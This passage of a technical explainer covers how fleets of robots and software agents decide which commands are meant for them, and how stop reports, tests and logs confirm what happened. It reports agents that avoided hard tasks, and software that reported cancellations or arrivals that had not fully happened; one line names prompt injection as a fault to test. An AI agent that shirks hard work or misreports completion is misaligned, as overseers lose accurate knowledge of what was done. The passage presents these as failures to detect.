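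The arrangement worked while the agents had many separate failing tests to choose from, but it failed when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and the rest, chosen at random, with the new one, which gave each agent different bugs to work on. A lock can keep two agents from claiming the same task, but somebody still has to divide the work into tasks that don't overlap.

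Locks can also greatly slow a team. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some agents failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking the lock. A later Cursor post, *self driving codebases*, says this arrangement "failed quickly".

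Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if somebody else had altered the file since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. That resembles diffusion of responsibility, since every agent could have taken a hard task and none had to. Cursor solved most of these problems by separating the roles. "Planner" agents create tasks, and each "worker" agent picks one up and stays with it until it is done. This mix of coordination and claiming let hundreds of agents work on one project. More coordination didn't always help, though. Lin's team also tried an "integrator" agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but found that it caused more bottlenecks than it removed.

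Claude Code's teams have a milder version of the forgotten lock. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. A designer could have claims expire unless the agent renews them. If robot 7 broke down on the way to the parcel, its claim would expire after a minute and robot 3 could take over. But if claims expired too soon, robot 3 would go after a parcel that robot 7 was still carrying.

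A lock also doesn't help if the same job is on the list twice. If three agents read Priya's message and each adds its own entry, such as "restart test server" or "reboot the test machine", a different agent can own each entry, and the server will restart three times. To prevent this, a single agent or program has to turn each message into a task.

### Choosing robots by looking at them

These methods suit orders that any agent could carry out. When the supervisor has particular robots in mind but doesn't name them, the robots need to compare what each has observed. In the classic experiment on this, Pourmehr, Monajjemi and colleagues (*You two! Take off!*, 2013) let a person form a team by looking at robots and saying how many to include.

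Each robot has a camera and face-detection software. The software checks many overlapping patches of the image and counts those that register as a face. This count, the robot's "face score", is higher when the person is looking straight at the camera. When the person says "You two", every robot that can see the face reports its score to a central database, and the two with the highest scores become the team. The command "Take off" then goes to both. An earlier version from the same laboratory, described in Couture-Beil, Vaughan and Mori's *Selecting and commanding individual robots*, used this kind of election to guarantee that exactly one robot responded.

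The election resolves cases where twelve robots each judge that the supervisor could mean them. It selects robots by rank, so no robot has to decide whether its own score is high enough. The supervisor's wording gives the number of addressees, so the robots know how many to select.

Pourmehr and colleagues ran 198 trials with three laptops standing in for robots. The laptops were at equal distances from the user, between 1 and 2.5 metres, and the angle between neighbours varied up to 90 degrees. Selecting a single robot worked best when the laptops were neither very close together nor far from the user. The middle laptop was harder to select than the others because either neighbour could be selected by mistake.

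The user first tried to select two robots by looking towards both at once. When the laptops were less than 15 degrees apart, this picked the right two of the three only 40 percent of the time. Random choice would have been right a third of the time, so the face scores helped very little. Looking at all three at once worked well at that spacing, but only three laptops were present, so none could be selected by mistake. When the laptops were further apart, the user couldn't face them all at once.

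Choosing robots one at a time worked over a much wider area. The user still said "You two", but looked at one robot and then the other, and the robot chosen in the first round was excluded from the second. The experimenters published the results as shaded maps rather than a single success rate. The maps show that when the user wanted all three robots, this method worked wherever the cameras could detect a face. When the user wanted two, it failed only when laptops were very close together.

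The user could also correct the team by looking at a robot and saying "Not you" to remove it or "And you" to add it. This works because choosing the addressees and giving the order are separate steps, so the user can remove a robot that wrongly joins the team before it acts. With a single command such as "You two, take off", the wrong drone would take off before the user could correct the mistake.

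The same laboratory tried a similar system on flying drones, with hand waves in place of words. *HRI in the Sky*, by Monajjemi, Wawerla and colleagues, describes an election that can also end without a winner: if no drone's face score reaches a minimum, the drones treat the person as not looking at any of them. A wave of the right hand adds the selected drone to the team, a wave of the left removes it, and waving both sends the whole team on its mission. The drones change the colour and blinking of their lights to show whether they are selected.

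In 15 trials with three drones, the system identified the drone the person was facing in all 82 interactions and the gesture in 75 of them (91 percent). Only ten trials (67 percent) went entirely as planned, because most took several gestures and one mistake was enough to make a trial fail. The system identified the right drone every time partly because the drones kept at least three metres apart to avoid each other's turbulence, whereas parked warehouse robots may nearly touch.

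### What has changed since 2013

Researchers still study how to select things by gesture, but often those things aren't robots. *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system for selecting objects and places by pointing. The system averages 15 readings of the spot a person is pointing at, and accepts them only if they all fall within five centimetres of the average. A similar steadiness check could help a robot ignore a passing glance. No one seems to have repeated the face-score experiment recently with a fleet of a dozen or more robots.

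In much of the newer work, the user makes fewer choices. In 2013, the user picked the robots and had to learn a small set of phrases. With language models, a user can describe a goal in ordinary words and let the software decide which robot does what. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) tested such a planner on simulated household robots in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*. In one mission, three robots had to deliver several foods to a table and a sink, and robot 1 was never to pick up a knife. The user didn't say which robot should deliver what, and named a robot only in the ban, which is a stop order given in advance.

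Wang and colleagues avoid duplicates by having the robots choose in turn. Robot 1's language model picks an action, robot 2's model is given that choice before picking its own, and so on. If the others have already taken every task, a robot can choose to stay idle. Two robots can't claim the same task at the same moment, so they don't need a lock. However, the last of fifteen robots has to wait for the other fourteen to choose.

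### When a question is worth its price

An agent that doesn't know whether an order is meant for it can also ask. Tests such as LOOKAWAY don't cover this, because models could only respond or stay silent.

Let Q be the cost of a question, including the interruption and the delay, and assume that the answer is quick and correct. As before, p is the probability that the order addresses the agent, F the cost of a false acceptance and M the cost of a missed command. Obeying costs (1 − p)F on average, ignoring costs pM, and asking costs Q whatever the answer is. Asking is therefore the cheapest choice when:

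Q < pM and Q < (1 − p)F

Solving each condition for p gives:

Q/M < p < 1 − Q/F

The agent now uses two thresholds instead of one. It ignores the order below Q/M, obeys it above 1 − Q/F, and asks in between. At the old threshold, F / (F + M), obeying and ignoring have the same expected loss, FM / (F + M). If the loss from asking, Q, is greater than that, asking is never worthwhile.

For "Take that to bay 4", F was 20 and M was 1, measured in late deliveries. If a question costs a fifth of a late delivery, the comparison looks like this:

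| Probability that robot 4 is the addressee | Cost of obeying | Cost of ignoring | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (no cues) | 18.3 | 0.08 | 0.2 | Ignore |
| 30% | 14 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Ask |
| 97% | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.2 | Ask |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.2 | Obey |

If robot 4 could only obey or ignore the order, it would have ignored it at 30 percent and obeyed it at 97 percent. When it can also ask, asking is better in both cases. The proposal's advice to decline when in doubt therefore holds only when p is low or Q, the loss from asking, is large. If the supervisor has gone home, for example, Q could be a whole night's delay, and declining is again the right choice.

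With a stop order, the robot should still hold first and ask afterwards, because the danger continues while it waits for an answer.

### How people and language models ask

People often don't ask before acting. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 typed conversations in which an "architect" told a "builder" what to construct from coloured blocks in Minecraft. Only the architect could see the target. The conversations contained 182 clarification questions and 218 requests for confirmation, but people hardly ever asked what an ambiguous word such as "that" referred to. Instead, they asked about the task, such as what colour the blocks should be or whether to repeat a pattern.

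When a reference was ambiguous, builders usually guessed, built something and checked with "Like that?" In one conversation, the architect mentioned "the previous one", and the builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. Given the same conversation up to that point, a language model asked which of two meanings the architect meant.

The corpus included 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the game world, such as "the red end" of a row with red blocks at both ends. The human builders asked about none of them at the time. Llama 3.3, the largest model in the comparison, asked a relevant question about five. Llama 2, an older model, asked about three when its prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning and about none otherwise. The models had instructions to include a question whenever an order might be unclear, which is probably part of why some asked more than the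 human builders did. People tended to act and then check, which none of the models did.

Madge and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' questions would have led to better buildings. Asking about many of the ambiguous phrases would have wasted time. For example, when an architect says "that's great", it doesn't matter exactly what "that" refers to.

Guessing made sense for the builders because F was low. Removing a misplaced block takes a second. It also helped that there was only one builder, who never had to wonder whether an instruction was for somebody else. If twelve robots all started on the parcel before asking "Like that?", they would have blocked the aisle by the time they asked.

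### Setting the point at which a robot asks

The two thresholds require good probabilities, which language models may not supply. Conformal prediction works around this by using the model's scores on past cases whose right answers are known. It produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability the designer has chosen. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing robots, describes a rule from earlier work by Ren and colleagues in which the robot acts if the set contains only one option and asks if it contains several.

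Nothing in the method restricts it to kitchen tasks. To apply it to address, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 past commands whose addressees are known, and have the model give each robot a score between 0 and 1 for each command.
2. For each command, subtract the true addressee's score from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent guarantee, take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.75.
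4. For a new command, keep every robot with a score of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

If the model gives robot 7 a score of 0.6 and robot 3 a score of 0.3 for "Take that to bay 4", both stay in the set, and the fleet asks which of them should go. If robot 7 scores 0.9 and no other robot reaches 0.25, robot 7 goes without asking. The scores don't have to be true probabilities, because step 3 corrects for a consistently overconfident model.

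The guarantee holds only if new commands resemble the old ones, so a new supervisor or a noisier hall could break it. It is also an average over all commands, so the set could contain the right robot for nearly every routine delivery and still often miss it on rare orders. A 90 percent guarantee allows the right robot to be missing from the set up to a tenth of the time. If the set then contains just one wrong robot, that robot sets off without a question. With the costs in the table above, a robot should obey only when it is at least 99 percent likely that the command addresses it, so the designer would have to set a stricter target and accept more questions.

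Wang and colleagues applied the method to whole teams, with actions instead of addressees as the options. At each turn, a robot's language model scored 28 possible actions. When several remained in the set, the robot could first ask its teammates to choose again in a different order, and then ask a person to pick from the set. The main tests covered 110 missions for teams of up to 15 robots and skipped the teammates' step to save computing costs. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

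| Target for successful missions | Missions that succeeded | Decisions on which robots asked a person |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.6% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 8.1% |

Llama 2, a weaker model, asked for help more often, on 25 percent of decisions at the lower target and 40 percent at the higher one. All these models are old, so current ones would probably ask less. The simulated robots also carried out every action perfectly, whereas real robots sometimes drop things.

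Even a low rate of questions adds up across a fleet. If each of twelve robots asked about 4.4 percent of its decisions, the supervisor would get about one question every two rounds of decisions. At 8.1 percent, the supervisor would get nearly one every round.

Letting each robot decide for itself produced fewer questions than planning for the whole team. With two robots, Llama 3 and a 90 percent target, robots choosing in turn asked questions on 8 percent of decisions, compared with 30 percent for a central planner that had to choose among 784 (28 × 28) combinations. Keeping a separate set of options for each robot also shows which robot is unsure, which a single set of combinations doesn't.

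In an extra test, Wang and colleagues took five missions in which a robot was unsure and had the team choose again in a different order. This resolved the uncertainty in two of them. In one of the two, robot 1 couldn't decide between going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that contained it. When robot 2 chose first, only the fridge was left in robot 1's set of options. Changing the order barely alters the information the models receive, so this kind of help from teammates is unreliable.

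Designers can also train a model to need less help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes fine-tuning a robot's language model for use with conformal prediction. This training produced smaller sets of options than the methods it was compared with, so the user had fewer questions to answer.

### Why one agent should ask for all of them

Suppose twelve robots hear "Take that to bay 4" with no cue about which one is meant. Each has an 8 percent chance of being the addressee, so its expected loss is 0.08 if it ignores the order and 0.2 if it asks. Each robot therefore stays silent, because it counts only a twelfth of the benefit of asking. For the fleet, one question would add a loss of 0.2 but prevent a loss of 1 from a late parcel. If all twelve ask, the questions add up to a loss of 2.4, which is more than the loss from the late parcel.

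If all twelve robots ask "Do you mean me?" and the supervisor says "Yes", each can take the answer as its own. One robot should ask for the whole group, using a question that the supervisor can answer with a name, such as "Robot 3 or robot 7?" The robots can choose which one asks the same way they choose one for a parcel, for example by electing the robot with the highest face score.

A fleet can also give the job permanently to a spokesperson, one agent that talks to people for all the others. Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues (2020), in *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson*, tried this in a simulated wildfire. Participants had ten drones and one rescue vehicle to evacuate five groups of residents from a town. They spoke to an animated character on a screen, which passed on their orders, reported what the drones had found and offered advice. For an order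 like "Search the north side", the participant could say how many drones to send, and those drones divided the area among themselves.

Two people in another room listened to the participants. One entered the orders for the drones, and the other chose what the character and the residents said. The study therefore tested whether a spokesperson is a good idea, but not whether software could act as one. Current language models could probably do much of what the two people did.

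Of 31 participants, 29 completed two rounds, saving an average of 2.1 groups in the first and 3.0 in the second. Participants improved with practice, but this doesn't show that the spokesperson helped, because nobody did the task without one. The experimenters noted that participants who asked the spokesperson for advice generally did better, while those who tried to direct drones one by one were too slow to save many lives. One participant chatted with the spokesperson a great deal but never followed its suggestions and saved nobody. This suggests that the spokesperson's advice helped, but people who asked for it may simply have been better at the task.

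With a spokesperson, every spoken action order has the same addressee, so the drones don't have to guess which of them it is for. But the spokesperson becomes the coordinator, with a coordinator's weaknesses. If it mishears "north" as "south", the whole search goes the wrong way, and if it crashes, the operator can't reach anyone. Stop orders especially shouldn't go through the spokesperson, because a drone would have to wait for it to interpret a shout before holding. Each drone should therefore listen for "Stop!" itself and leave action orders to the spokesperson.

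## Confirming who obeyed and testing the fleet

Even if every drone listens for "Stop!" itself, the operator still has to check whether they all stopped. The operator can watch three drones in a laboratory, but not twelve robots behind shelves or a fleet of software agents. The agents therefore have to report back, and the operator has to know what each report proves.

### What an acknowledgement shows

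After "Robot 7, take that to bay 4", robot 7 could send an acknowledgement at three points:

| Robot 7's report | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Received" | The message arrived | Robot 7 may think the order is for robot 3 |
| "That's for me" | Robot 7 took the order as addressed to it | Robot 3 may have reported the same |
| "Done" | Robot 7's software considers the job finished | The parcel may be the wrong one |

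Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for software agents, lists separate states for a task that an agent has acknowledged, is working on or has completed. When a fleet shares a channel, it is especially useful for each agent to report whether it thinks a command is for it, and bystanders should do so too. If all twelve robots report "not for me", fleet control can detect at once that nobody is fetching the parcel. If two report "for me", it can call one off before they meet in the aisle. Twelve spoken replies to every order would be too many to listen to, so the robots should reply over the network, and the supervisor should be alerted only when the number of "for me" reports is wrong.

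A single "done" for a whole group can be misleading. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) ran twenty simulated robots that took commands in ordinary language. In one run, the path-planning software reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the command had included, was still at its starting position. The software had revised its plan and dropped robot 0 from the list it used to check arrivals, so the report covered only the remaining robots. Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting the requested, planned, skipped and arrived robots separately. After "Everybody back to the dock", a supervisor who reads "12 requested, 11 planned, 1 skipped, 11 arrived" knows that one robot was left out.

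A report that an agent has stopped needs the same care. *Cancel Agent Task*, part of the documentation for the agent framework Agno, warns that the status "canceled" acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that the agent has stopped working. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that in all of them some work could still take effect after the software reported a cancellation.

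The robot interface VDA 5050 is stricter, since a robot may report a pause or cancellation as finished only once it is no longer moving. Until then the order counts as running, and if something such as a hardware switch prevents the pause, the robot reports a failure. Slack's *agent_session_stopped* event works similarly in a chat. When a user clicks the stop button, the app should end its work, clean up and then confirm to the user that the work has stopped.

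### What OpenClaw reports after a stop

Suppose Priya types "/stop" while her OpenClaw agent has three sub-agents at work. OpenClaw reports how many stopped and how many failed to, and it treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. If she sees "2 stopped, 1 failed", she can list the sub-agents that are still running and try again. If OpenClaw had reported only "Stopped", she would have thought the load test was over.

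OpenClaw treats stopping and cleaning up as separate steps. If a sub-agent stops but its cleanup fails, OpenClaw still counts it as stopped and reports the cleanup error separately. It also warns that acknowledging a stop request doesn't mean all the cleanup is finished.

Even when the count is correct, commands that an agent deliberately started in the background keep running after it stops. Priya could read "3 stopped, 0 failed" while a load test launched that way keeps slowing the server down. A better report would list these commands. For a fleet of robots, it should also give names, because a supervisor who reads "11 stopped, 1 failed" doesn't know which aisle to stay out of.

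### When an agent doesn't answer

Suppose the supervisor shouts "Everybody stop!" and eleven robots confirm, but Robot 9 doesn't. Robot 9 may have stopped without its confirmation getting through, since VDA 5050 sends both orders and status messages on a best-effort basis. It may also have missed the shout, taken it as meant for others or failed to brake. The supervisor can't distinguish these cases on the screen.

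Fleet control should therefore treat a missing confirmation as a failed stop until it can confirm that the robot stopped. It can ask robot 9 for a fresh status message or send the pause again. VDA marks the pause order as safe to repeat, because pausing a paused robot changes nothing. It doesn't mark picking up a load that way, so when a robot doesn't confirm an action order, fleet control should check what the robot has done before resending anything.

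The message broker passes messages between the robots and fleet control. If robot 9 drops off the network, the broker sends out a notice that the robot stored there in advance. The notice explains why the robot is silent, but it doesn't mean the aisle is safe, because a disconnected robot may still drive to the last point fleet control cleared it to reach. To be sure the aisle is safe, the supervisor needs a camera, a colleague or a button on the robot itself.

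Silence is less alarming after an action order than after a halt order. If no agent confirms "Take that to bay 4", the parcel waits and the supervisor can ask again. An agent should halt before it confirms a halt order, but confirm that it is taking a job before it sets off.

### Resuming by name

An order to resume should name the agents it releases, individually or as a group. Otherwise it can release an agent that somebody else stopped. Suppose a supervisor has halted robot 7 to protect a colleague, and a technician has halted robot 3 to free a jammed wheel. If the supervisor says "OK, carry on" and both robots obey, robot 3 will start moving while the technician's hand is still in the wheel.

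A name alone doesn't help if both people have stopped the same robot. Under VDA 5050, the second pause changes nothing, so a single resume order would seem to lift both pauses. A safer design would record who ordered each stop and keep the robot still until each person, or someone with authority over both, had lifted the stop.

Missing a resume order does little harm, because the agent stays where it is. The supervisor can take the names for the order from the list of agents that confirmed the stop, then check that each one reports moving again. As a similar precaution, OpenClaw's automatic recovery after a restart skips sub-agents that somebody explicitly stopped.

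### Commands to test

Acknowledgements reveal mistakes in daily use, but an operator should find most of them before people walk among the robots. A test can combine the two command types with the four kinds of address (one named agent, a group, any one agent, all agents) and with clear, ambiguous and conflicting cues. That makes 24 combinations, or 21 without any-one stop orders, which hardly occur. For orders meant for robot 7, the cues could vary like this:

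| Cues | Stop order | Action order |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Robot 7, stop!", said while facing robot 7 | "Robot 7, take that to bay 4", said while facing robot 7 |
| Ambiguous | "Stop!" from behind a rack | "Take that to bay 4", said while looking at the parcel |
| Conflicting | "Robot 7, stop!", said while facing robot 3 | "Take that to bay 4", said while facing robot 3, just after robot 7 asked for work |

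The tester should fix the intended addressee before each trial, as Al-Ratrout and colleagues did in LOOKAWAY, their set of scripted conversations. In ambiguous trials, where no robot can be expected to guess the addressee, the tester should instead check that the fleet follows its rule for doubtful cases. Under the proposal, all twelve robots should halt after the shout from behind the rack, and none should fetch the parcel without asking.

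Some trials should cover cases that are easy to forget:

- **Quoted commands.** "He said stop" may be part of a story, but "Maria says stop" may pass on a real order. A test needs both, along with "Don't stop" and a "Stop!" from a television.
- **Similar names.** The supervisor calls robot 5 in a noisy hall where robot 9 is closer, or a user messages "tester" when "tester-2" is also running.
- **Agents that have just joined or left.** A robot enters aisle 3 a second after "Everyone in aisle 3, stop", or a command names a robot that went for repair this morning.
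- **Faults.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deliberately causing timeouts, crashes, invented answers and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. A fleet test could add lost messages, including lost confirmations.

Testers should check what the robots did as well as what they planned. Tuzov and colleagues built a benchmark of 44 written commands. A response passes if its plan meets certain requirements. One case checks that the plan uses the right robots and gives each its own destination, but not that the destinations are the ones the command asked for. Their simulation tracks where the robots go, but it counts a delivery as complete once a robot has been in the pickup zone and then the drop-off zone, even if it carried nothing.

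### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a tester gives a fleet of twelve robots 100 orders, each meant for one robot. The robots make 1,200 decisions, and 1,100 of those should be to ignore the order. The table compares a fleet whose robots ignore every order with one whose robots accept every order meant for them, but also 10 percent of those meant for others. The last figure in the table assumes that the robots err independently.

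| | Ignores everything | Obeys too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Missed commands | 100% | 0% |
| False acceptances | 0% | 10% |
| Orders that the whole fleet handled correctly | 0% | 31% |

The useless fleet scores higher on overall accuracy. The same thing happens on LOOKAWAY's clear turns, where 240 are meant for the agent and 640 for the other person. An agent that never spoke would be right on 73 percent of these turns, while Nemotron, which answered every turn meant for it and most of the others, would be right on about 55 percent.

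A tester should report missed commands as a share of the commands meant for an agent, and false acceptances as a share of the commands meant for others. Stop commands and action commands need separate figures because the harm from an error differs so much between them.

The share of orders that the whole fleet handled correctly is closest to what the supervisor experiences, because errors that are rare for one robot add up across twelve. An action order should count as correct only if the right robots carried it out and no others did. That standard would be too strict for stop orders, because the proposal accepts needless halts in return for fewer missed ones. For stop orders, a tester could report how often every addressee stopped and, separately, how many other robots halted.

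### How a study of meeting assistants scores both errors

*Speak for Me* describes a test of when an agent in a group should speak or stay quiet. The researchers replayed recordings of 137 design meetings with a language model standing in for one of the four participants. They picked out 1,126 ideas the real participant had contributed and checked whether the model made the same point within a five-turn window.

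They compared a model that read only the transcript with a system that also kept a running record of the meeting, including open questions and who had the floor:

| Outcome | Transcript only | With a record of the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Made the right point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but got no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent throughout | 51.4% | 2.5% |

The record nearly eliminated omissions and doubled successes, but it also doubled failed attempts. Not all of the failures were intrusions. Some made the right point too late or incompletely, while others made a different point or went off topic.

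The study's design treats a missed opportunity and an inappropriate interruption as equally bad. That implies a threshold of 50 percent, which may suit a meeting but not commands like "Stop!" or "Take that to bay 4". The test also starts from moments when the real participant had something to say, so it provides less evidence of how the model behaves during long periods when it should stay quiet. The main results don't include a separate rate of inappropriate interruptions. The closest figure comes from a smaller test on ten research-group meetings, where the system's decisions to speak were right 74.9 percent of the time. This suggests that about a quarter came at the wrong moment.

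On 20 of the meetings, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of points made in time from 53.7 to 70.9 percent, but it also raised off-topic contributions from 5.2 to 18.0 percent. Because a new model can change the balance of errors in this way, an operator should repeat a fleet's tests after every model update, even if the thresholds haven't changed.

Testers also need to time each response. With GPT-4o, the system took about 11 seconds on average to respond, not counting a delay the researchers had built in. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover nearly 17 metres in that time, so a correct decision to stop could still come too late.

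### How many trials are enough

A short test can easily miss a rare error. Khan points out that something that happens 3 percent of the time has almost a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 100 runs. The same calculation gives the number of trials that a fleet test needs. If a robot misses a share r of its stop orders, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

A robot with a miss rate of at least 1 percent has at most a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. If it does get through them, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below about 1 percent. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes 3,000 trials without a miss, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.050. In general, n trials without an error support an error rate below about 3/n.

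Each miss raises the number of trials:

| Misses during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

In the fleet of twelve discussed earlier, each robot can miss at most one stop order in 1,200. Confirming that a single robot meets this limit would take about 3,600 trials without a miss.

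The trials also have to be independent. If twelve identical robots hear the same 25 shouts, the tester gets 300 results, but the robots may all fail on the same shout. In the worst case, the 300 results are worth only 25 trials, which can't rule out a miss rate of 11 percent. Playing one recording 300 times is even worse. The voices, wording, noise and positions have to vary about as much as they will in use.

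A tester who changes the software after a failed run has to start counting successes again from zero. In one series by Tuzov and colleagues, three of five original runs completed every task. After a change to the software, they replaced the two unsuccessful runs with new ones, so the selected series showed five successes out of five. They disclose this and warn that their results don't estimate a completion rate. Without that disclosure, replacing failed runs could make an unreliable fleet look reliable.

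At one trial every 30 seconds, 300 trials of each of the 21 combinations would take 52.5 hours, and 3,000 of each would take more than three weeks without a break. Testers can run many of these trials faster with recorded commands and simulated robots. It makes sense to use most of the time with real robots to test for the most serious errors, which are missed stop orders and false acceptances of action orders, especially "Resume".

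### A missing benchmark

There seems to be no published benchmark that tests whether each agent in a fleet can tell which commands are meant for it when mistakes have real consequences. The addressee tests described earlier use conversations in which a wrong answer costs little, and recent multi-robot benchmarks measure other skills:

- *RoboTeam* (2026) has several agents control many robot arms while the world keeps moving, so slow decisions matter.
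- *DeCoNav-Act* (2026) tests robots that move around and handle objects together. Its current agents rarely complete a handoff from start to finish.
- *HM3D-M3* (2026) sends teams to find several objects in scanned buildings and scores the team as a whole, so a redundant robot costs something. Earlier multi-robot tests counted a search as a success as soon as any robot arrived.

A benchmark for addressee decisions could build on these by letting every robot hear every command, adding people who also talk to each other, and weighting missed commands and false acceptances differently. Until one exists, operators can't compare two products' addressee decisions on the same test, and a vendor's accuracy figure may come from a test in which most commands were for somebody else.

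### What to log and what to watch for

To find out why nobody took a parcel to bay 4, an engineer needs to know what every robot heard and decided. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends attaching a correlation ID, a shared reference number, to every call to an agent. In a fleet, each command could have one, and every agent that received the command would log its own entry under that number. The entries should show:

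- the words, the sender, the channel and the time;
- whether the agent took the command for a stop order or an action order;
- the agent's estimate that it was the addressee, and the threshold it used;
- what the agent did and when, including if it did nothing;
- whether the speaker repeated or corrected the command soon afterwards.

Agents that ignore a command must log it too, because a missed command otherwise leaves no trace. *Speak for Me* notes that when its transcript-only model stayed silent, there was no record of which step had gone wrong. Repetitions and corrections are an easy way to find errors in daily use. If a supervisor says "Stop!" twice in three seconds, a robot may have missed the first one, and "Not you!" almost certainly means a robot accepted a command that wasn't meant for it.

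| Sign of trouble | What it looks like in the log | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Two agents accept the same any-one order | Whether the order became two tasks, or two agents claimed one |
| Unanswered orders | Every agent reports "not for me", or the speaker repeats the order | Whether the threshold is too high, or a name is out of date |
| Partial stops | Fewer agents confirm a stop than it covered | Lost messages, and work running in the background |
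| Frequent accidental halts | Agents halt and somebody releases them seconds later | Televisions, loud conversations and similar names |

Duplicated work is easy to overlook because the job still gets done. In three of 13 selected language-model runs by Tuzov and colleagues, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that already had one. All three runs completed every task, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would have seen nothing wrong.

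Too few accidental halts can also be a bad sign. A fleet with a low threshold for stop orders should occasionally halt when it doesn't need to. If a month passes without an accidental halt, the supervisors may have become more careful with their words, or somebody may have switched off the microphones. The operator can find out by calling a test stop and counting the confirmations.
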